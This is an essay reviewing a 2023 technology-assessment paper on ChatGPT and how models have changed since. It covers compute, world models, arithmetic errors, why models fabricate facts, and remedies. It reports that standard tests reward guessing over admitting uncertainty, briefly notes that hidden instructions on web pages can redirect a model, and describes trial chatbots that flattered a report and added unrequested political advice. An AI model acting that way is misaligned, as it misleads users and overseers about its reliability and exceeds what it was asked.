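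Developers have since used far more computing power and learned to get more out of it. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter and token. According to a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶, including some that advanced the state of the art. He added that much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms and not only from more computing power. Still, 10²⁶ is more than 300 times GPT-3's total, so a model below that limit could use far more computation than the one that worried Albrecht.

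In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the research group Epoch AI measures improvements in algorithms by how much less computation a model needs to reach the same ability. In practice, the effect of better algorithms is hard to separate from the effect of scale, because some improvements help mainly in large models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the transformer as an example. Compared with an older recurrent design, it cut the computation needed by a factor of about 6 in small training runs of 10¹⁵ operations, and by a factor of 28 in runs a hundred times larger.

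Fine-tuning has also become a larger source of progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index combining many tests rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with a stronger focus on reinforcement learning. Progress in pretraining has sped up too. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a sample of the company's own code has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did between 2022 and 2025. Larger models, more data or better methods can all lower the loss, so this figure alone does not show which was responsible. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities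 for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it also leaves out what models learn later through reinforcement learning, such as solving science problems and writing code.

Albrecht was therefore right to doubt that size alone would be enough. Grok 4's developer later pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals, according to the news site Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* But Albrecht underestimated how much progress was still to come, including from pretraining. His concern about resources still applies after GPT-3, because more efficient training has not reduced the industry's demand for hardware. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

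## What the paper says the models can do, and why they make things up

Albrecht groups the models' strengths under three headings. They can rework a text the user supplies, for instance by putting it into the language of primary school children. They can write new texts in a given style, as Floridi and Chiriatti found in 2020 when they had GPT-3 continue an Italian sonnet. And they can interpret a request and keep up a conversation about it over several turns. Google has used BERT to interpret search queries since 2019, making them more precise before the search starts. Albrecht adds that ChatGPT carries out even simply worded instructions as intended "astonishingly often".

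### Whether the models understand anything

Experts disagreed about the last of these abilities, interpreting requests, because it looks like understanding. The linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", which string words together by statistical patterns without reference to their meaning. Noam Chomsky and two co-authors argued that the models process huge amounts of data but cannot form abstractions, such as the laws that govern the things a text is about. Other researchers attributed the ability to interpret tasks to the models' size and thought larger models might gain further abilities.

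Albrecht reports both positions neutrally in his chapter on technical foundations, but sides with the sceptics in the chapter on limits, where he himself writes that the systems cannot develop a human-like understanding of their answers or of whether they are correct. He supports this with Bender's view that the output is not based on any intention to communicate or any model of the world. Yet a few pages earlier he says that transformers capture some abstract relationships, such as semantic concepts and the context of ambiguous words. This is hard to reconcile with Chomsky's claim, and Albrecht does not try to do so.

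Kenneth Li and colleagues tested the claim about world models in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) by looking for such a model in the numbers inside a network. They trained a small GPT-style network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They could then read off which player held which square from the network's internal numbers. When they changed those numbers, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the board the new numbers represented. A network that learns only to continue sequences can therefore build a usable model of what the sequences describe.

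Such a model can also be badly flawed. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on directions for taxi rides in New York. It nearly always proposed legal turns, but the street map implied by its output contained streets that do not exist. Its directions became much worse when the researchers forced detours.

Eppler and Heil (2025) argue in *Generative KI für TA* that generative AI will keep producing incoherent output as long as it lacks a realistic model of the physical world. Both work at ITAS, the institute that runs TAB. They point to OpenAI's video generator Sora, which learned how things move from many videos but produces clips in which objects don't persist. Sora is a good example of the problem in video, but it provides little evidence about what a text model can represent.

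The Othello result was available before Albrecht wrote, so the flat denial of any world model was already too strong in April 2023. The result does not show that ChatGPT had a good world model, since Othello has only 64 squares and fixed rules. Experiments of this kind also do not settle whether an internal model amounts to understanding "in the human sense", a phrase Albrecht leaves undefined.

### Arithmetic and logic

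Albrecht writes that calculation errors may seem odd in a computer program, but he would expect them from a model trained mainly on text. The studies he cites found wrong calculations, especially with large numbers, and trouble with logical problems. ChatGPT also presented its wrong answers as plausible and correct, including the claim that ten kilograms of iron weigh more than ten kilograms of feathers.

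His explanation works well for arithmetic. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) gives the example of 1,241 × 123, for which GPT-3 wrote 14812 instead of 152,643. Few texts are likely to contain that exact calculation, so GPT-3 would have needed to learn how to multiply, which it had not done reliably.

The mistake about iron and feathers needs another explanation, because the question involves no calculation. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) discuss a version with a pound of feathers and a pound of lead, and suggest that such questions may be rare in the training data. But the riddle is well known, so rarity is not an obvious cause. Eppler and Heil's explanation of a similar mistake seems more likely. When a reasoning model failed at an altered river-crossing puzzle, they supposed that it had carried over the structure of the familiar version.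 Similarly, most texts that compare iron with feathers treat iron as the heavier material, and the question departs from that pattern only in a small detail, the equal weights.

Models can overcome some of these weaknesses by writing out intermediate steps. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered "2" or "3". The model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", not as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly answered one. Each step it wrote became part of the text it used to calculate the next step.

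Mathematics has since become one of AI's strongest fields. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath test, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Dan Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that solves half of a Millennium Prize problem, and that a committee of outside experts accepted it in November.

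Albrecht's description of ChatGPT's weakness was fair for early 2023, but he and his colleagues later turned it into a general rule. *Generative AI in Policy-Oriented Technology Assessment* (Jahnel, Nentwich et al., 2025), which Albrecht co-wrote, says that "logical problem-solving should not be expected from LLMs" (large language models), citing a paper from 2020, two years before ChatGPT. The mathematics that LLMs have done in 2026 has refuted this rule.

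Models can still get easy questions wrong. Kelly and colleagues (2026) built *Humanity's First Exam* from 544 questions that people find easy, starting from ones that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on one try. The average fell to 86% when the researchers required correct answers across repeated tries and slightly changed versions of a question. Simple mistakes like the one about the feathers have therefore become uncommon in the best models, but a model that answers correctly once may still get the question wrong the next time.

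### How fabricated output arises

Albrecht traces invented facts to the way developers build the models. In pretraining, a network learns to continue text plausibly, and a false sentence can be just as plausible as a true one. The network has no separate store of knowledge to look up answers in. Fine-tuning then focuses on giving an answer, so ChatGPT writes one even when it has nothing to base it on. The model composes references the same way as any other text, with no connection to a real document, so the title, author and web address may all look right even though the source does not exist.

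In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title and a different wrong year (2002, 2005 and 2007), when the correct year was 2001.

They also show mathematically why pretraining leads to such errors, even if every sentence in the training text is true. Their argument compares writing a correct statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is correct. A model counts as accepting a statement if it gives it more than a certain probability. On a test set made up half of true statements and half of random errors, the two tasks are related as follows:

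share of errors in the model's output ≥ 2 × share of statements it misjudges − (number of valid answers ÷ number of wrong answers) − δ

The last term, δ, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

A question about someone's birthday has two valid answers (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones. If a model misjudges 10% of statements about birthdays and δ is close to zero, at least 19.5% of its answers will be wrong (2 × 10% − 0.5%).

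Birthdays are especially hard because no pattern connects them, so knowing a million of them does not help a model work out the next. The model must have seen each one, preferably more than once. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model with only pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears in many texts.

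This supports the first part of Albrecht's explanation and makes it more precise. The risk of fabrication is greatest for facts that are both arbitrary and rare, which is why invented references are a typical failure. Albrecht's point that nobody had checked the training texts for accuracy matters less here, because models would make things up even if those texts contained no errors.

Kalai and colleagues also explain why later training does not stop models from making things up. Developers compare models on standard tests, most of which give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average, while answering "I don't know" earns none. Nine of the ten popular tests the researchers examined are scored this way.

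They propose stating a confidence threshold in each question and penalising wrong answers accordingly. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake would lose nine points. The same guess, with a 30% chance of being right, would then score −6 on average (0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 9), so "I don't know" would be the better answer.

This fits a criticism Albrecht reports, that chatbots do not disclose their uncertainty or lack of knowledge. But the researchers show only that the tests reward guessing, not how much of the fabrication in real products comes from those tests. Three of the four work at OpenAI, which itself decides which scores to train its models for.

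### Repeating falsehoods

Albrecht cites Lin and colleagues for the claim that pretrained models are not very faithful to facts and that models with more parameters give factual answers less often. The study does not support such a general claim.

Lin and colleagues compiled 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief, on subjects including health, law and conspiracy theories. They tested an initial batch on the largest version of GPT-3 and discarded the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then added 380 untested questions. They put all 817 to several models, not including ChatGPT, and judged the answers by hand. An evasive reply such as "No comment" counted as true, so they also recorded whether each answer was informative.

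| Answers | Best model (GPT-3 with a prompt encouraging truthfulness) | Human participant |
|---|---|---|
| True | 58% | 94% |
| True and informative | 21% | 87% |
| False and informative | 42% | 6% |

The human figures come from one person, who answered 250 of the questions. Unlike the model, that person could use the internet, so the gap looks larger than it would under equal conditions.

Larger models generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied only that you smash a mirror, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck, a superstition it had learned from people's texts. But the larger models did better when the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. The study therefore measures how readily models repeat common misconceptions, not how accurate they are in general.

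The distinction matters because more training text can help a model learn a rare fact but can also reinforce a popular error. Lin and colleagues expected fine-tuning to be more promising than increasing model size alone, and ChatGPT had been fine-tuned.

### "Halluzinieren" or "Fabulieren"

Experts usually call fabricated output "hallucination", or "Halluzinieren" in German. Albrecht defines it as output that seems plausible but that the underlying data do not support. He also reports the biologist Carl Bergstrom's objection that the word makes a consequence of design decisions sound like an illness. Albrecht suggests "Fabulieren", or telling tales, which avoids the medical overtones but still describes a calculation as a human activity.

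His definition leads to odd results when applied strictly. *Innovation* (2026) describes a mathematical framework by Kalai and Vempala that uses a similar one. In this framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia. A true statement missing from Wikipedia would therefore count as a hallucination, while a superstition copied from the training text would not. To decide whether to trust an answer, it is more useful to ask whether it is true and whether its sources exist.

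Bergstrom also claimed that more time and effort would not solve the problem, because ChatGPT lacks a model of knowledge. At most, new approaches in AI research might solve it. Kalai and colleagues disagree that such errors are inevitable. A simple program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator and reply "I don't know" to everything else, and it would never make anything up. Such errors are therefore avoidable in principle, but this program would be far less useful than ChatGPT. The practical difficulty is to reduce fabrication while keeping a chatbot able to answer a wide range of questions.

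### Search, plugins and other remedies

Albrecht describes several ways of connecting language models to reliable knowledge. One is retrieval, in which a model looks up outside documents or databases while it answers. Google's LaMDA and DeepMind's Sparrow could already do this. Another is the plugin, an add-on that OpenAI introduced for ChatGPT in March 2023. With the Wolfram Alpha plugin, ChatGPT could translate a user's question into Wolfram's programming language and then put the search engine's result into words. A plugin for the automation service Zapier let ChatGPT send emails as well as write them.

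OpenAI dropped the plugins in 2024, but the idea behind them became standard. Chatbots now search the internet, process company data and carry out tasks in other software, as Eppler and Heil describe. Search partly makes up for the model's lack of information newer than its training text, and it gives users real documents to check. It also lets attackers hide instructions on a web page to change the behaviour of a model that reads it, a risk Albrecht foresaw in a footnote.

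Access to current information has not made the answers reliable. NPR (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported on a test of seven chatbots before the US midterm elections. In October 2026, 14% of their answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The share was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit behind the test says it got comparable results on the website. The figures include outdated answers, so they do not measure fabrication alone, but they show that errors remained common on a subject where official information exists and a mistake can make someone lose their vote.

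Albrecht also mentions human feedback on whether answers are true. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that feedback and related training methods reduce fabricated output, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Such training probably works less well for rare facts, because a rater has to look them up to notice a mistake.

The last remedy was to train models on more than text. Albrecht gives the example of the word "tickle", which a language model can use without ever having felt it. Models that process images and sound have since become common, but they make new errors when interpreting images. In *Humanity's First Exam*, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text.

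### What Albrecht and TAB said later

In 2023 Albrecht was still cautious about how long the weaknesses would last. In an interview with the Helmholtz Association, a German research organisation, he said that ChatGPT had been weak in logic and mathematics "so far" and that it was too early for a final assessment of its effects (Helmholtz's *What ChatGPT means for education and science*).

In his 2024 chapter, Albrecht writes more categorically that text generators have no understanding of the texts they process and no connection to the world those texts describe. He calls them language models, not knowledge models, and cites Reinhard Heil of ITAS for the phrase. Eppler and Heil repeat it in 2025, and Jahnel and colleagues cite Heil that year for the similar statement that language models do not generate knowledge. These texts come from overlapping groups of colleagues who draw on one another's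 work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The phrase is a useful warning that a fluent answer may be false. But it is too strong as a description of the technology, since models store many facts in their parameters and often reproduce them correctly.

Eppler and Heil argue that the risks are structural and will remain however much developers improve the models. They point out that a chatbot lacks a world model, does not learn continuously from its conversations, and cannot take responsibility for a statement as a person can. Fine-tuning, they add, can overwrite things a model learned earlier. Their case is strongest on fabricated output, which has persisted through several generations of models. It is weaker on reasoning, where they were sceptical of the progress models had made by writing out intermediate steps, an approach that has since proved far more successful than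 they expected.

*Generative AI and parliamentary TA* (Riousset, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) describes a TAB working group that has tested AI tools since spring 2024, including chatbots for researching new topics. The office's rules reflect the concerns raised in the 2023 paper. TAB (2025) requires staff to check all AI output against other sources and forbids them to use AI as the only source of information. They also may not let it make decisions, such as judging an expert's report, or give it access to password-protected accounts.

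In a later post in the same series, Mehler, Albrecht and colleagues (2026) report on two of the trials. In one, TAB used machine learning to sort more than 1.2 million social media posts and newspaper articles into topics, and generative AI to summarise them. The results helped uncover gaps in the manual search but included errors that took a long time to check.

In the other, TAB set up three chatbots to review texts in the roles of a scientific advisory board, a policy adviser and a panel representing society. Specialists from several European parliamentary offices tested them on a report in October 2025. The chatbots were good at finding repetition and exaggerated claims, but they also missed things, praised the text too much and added political recommendations that nobody had asked for. Some specialists thought the chatbots took more time than they saved.

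Mehler and colleagues conclude that AI saves time on small, repetitive tasks such as translation, but does not yet save time overall on more complex work, because people still have to check the results.
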